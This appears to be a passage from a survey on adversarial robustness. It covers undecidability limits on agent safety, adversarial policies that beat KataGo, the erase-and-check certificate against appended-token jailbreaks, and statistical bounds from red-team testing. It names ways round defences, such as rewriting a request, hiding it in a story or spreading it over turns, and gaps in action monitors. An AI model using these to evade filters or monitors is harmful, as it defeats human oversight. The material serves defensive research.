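Policies about what a program will do when run are often undecidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI agents. It proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour while blocking nothing else, and that no finite blacklist can include all of those programs.

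These results limit what a defender can achieve if it must also be perfectly helpful. They don't contradict the safety theorems for co-training, because there the defender can always refuse. As Amer and colleagues point out, the results also don't establish a minimum error rate, since infinitely many mistakes may all involve texts that hardly ever appear. When outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, and the problem becomes the resources it requires.

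In practice, it helps to check actions as well as text. No algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will ever delete a certain file, but a monitor that sees each action before it happens can stop the deletion. Such a monitor can exactly enforce any decidable rule about sequences of actions, however the attacker worded the prompt. It helps less when the harm lies in the content of a permitted action, such as an email that gives away a secret.

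Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's conclusion about fixed defences but reply that real defences change. Suppose the attacks are *x₁*, *x₂*, *x₃* and so on, and the defence in round *t* covers the first *t* of them. Every version misses infinitely many attacks, but the developer eventually covers each attack. Vassilev similarly advises developers to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy. The proof doesn't give a method for constructing a prompt that works, so updates can still make attackers' task harder.

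### Trained adversaries in Go

The board game Go suits equilibrium reasoning far better than conversation does. It is finite and zero-sum, both players see the whole position, and the rules define every legal move. Yet Go programs that learn through self-play have turned out to be highly exploitable, even though they are much stronger than any human.

In an early test, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trained an attacker that learned to beat a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, in almost every game. Human Go players remove stones that are certain to be captured before they count the score, but the game software did not, so it scored some positions as losses for AlphaZero that people would have scored as wins. The attacker exploited this fault in the scoring, much as some attacks in co-training earn reward without obtaining anything harmful.

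The next attack exploited a weakness in how KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to recognize as being in danger. Human experts learned this "cyclic" attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

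Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to the start of a small share of its self-play games.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to resist it.
- They also trained a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame.

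They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often the new adversaries won. "Visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
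| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search often helped, as the two results for the separately trained adversary show. But that adversary still took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, and the gift attack took only 6%. In the gift attack, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing.

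The nine-round experiment is the closest to co-training. By the end, the defended program could beat every adversary from earlier rounds, and the final adversary could beat every earlier version of the program. Neither side had forgotten what it learned or cycled through old strategies. Contests between checkpoints in OpenAI's work and in DACE showed a similar pattern. Despite this steady progress, a new adversary won 81% of its games against the defended Go program.

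Almost all of the reliable attacks were cyclic, differing mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. To a human player, these are minor variations that call for the same defence. The programs apparently learned each variation separately, so a repair that should have covered all of them covered only some. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair works against a whole group of attacks just because they look alike to people.

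Defending against any one fixed attack was easy. FAR.AI, the research institute behind this work, also stresses this on its project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, and took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing ways to generate many different attacks with less computing power, or using population methods such as PSRO. They also suggest defences that update while an attacker is still trying to learn an exploit.

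A chatbot has one advantage over a Go program in that it can refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to keep playing. But a chatbot also faces many more possible moves, and refusing harmless requests makes it less useful. Nasr and colleagues found that most published defences for language models also fail once attackers adapt to them.

### Certificates for bounded changes

A developer can prove stronger claims about smaller sets of attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduces erase-and-check, which protects against attackers who add a limited number of tokens to a harmful request. To guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end, erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, erase-and-check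 treats the prompt as harmful. When an attacker has added no more than 20 tokens at the end, one of the versions is the original request. If the filter always flags that request, erase-and-check will therefore catch it with any such addition, including strings that nobody has tried.

This is the kind of worst-case guarantee that equilibrium theorems offer, and it doesn't require training to converge. It also applies to a known gap in the co-training of Paulus and colleagues, whose defenders remained vulnerable to GCG's meaningless strings.

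The number of checks rises quickly as the attacker can add more tokens in more places. If an attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere, and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, the filter must check 166,751 versions. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions are independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on such similar texts are probably far from independent, so the real rate should be lower, but the method did become less accurate on safe prompts as it erased more tokens.

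More importantly, the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request, hides it in a story or spreads it over several turns, because the original request is then not among the versions the filter checks. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, warns that defences tend to target specific attacks, while an attacker needs only one undefended route. A certificate permanently closes one such route, as long as the filter detects the plain request.

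### Statistical bounds

Testing on random attacks gives a different kind of guarantee. Suppose a developer draws *n* attacks independently from some distribution and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/*n*. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the success rate is probably no higher than 0.1%.

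That bound may still be too high if an attacker can make thousands of tries. It also assumes that the judge recognizes every success and that the attacks are new to the model. If the developer repairs the model and tests it again on the same attacks, the test gives no such bound, even if none of them succeed.

The most serious limit is that outside attackers choose their own distribution of prompts. If an attacker is at most *K* times as likely as the test to use any given prompt, the attacker's success rate is at most *K* times the rate in the test. With 3,000 clean trials and *K* = 100, the bound is 10%. But adaptive attackers who find a prompt that works send it every time. If the test would draw that prompt once in a billion trials, *K* is a billion and the bound is useless.

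The same calculation can apply to whole attackers instead of prompts. If a developer trains ten new attackers against a finished model and they all fail, the chance that another attacker trained the same way would succeed is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. To lower this bound to 5%, the developer would need 59 failures in a row. The bound covers only attackers from the same training procedure, and small changes to the procedure can matter a great deal. In the Go experiments, the researchers found the gift attack by starting the adversary from an early checkpoint, before it had fully learned the cyclic attack.
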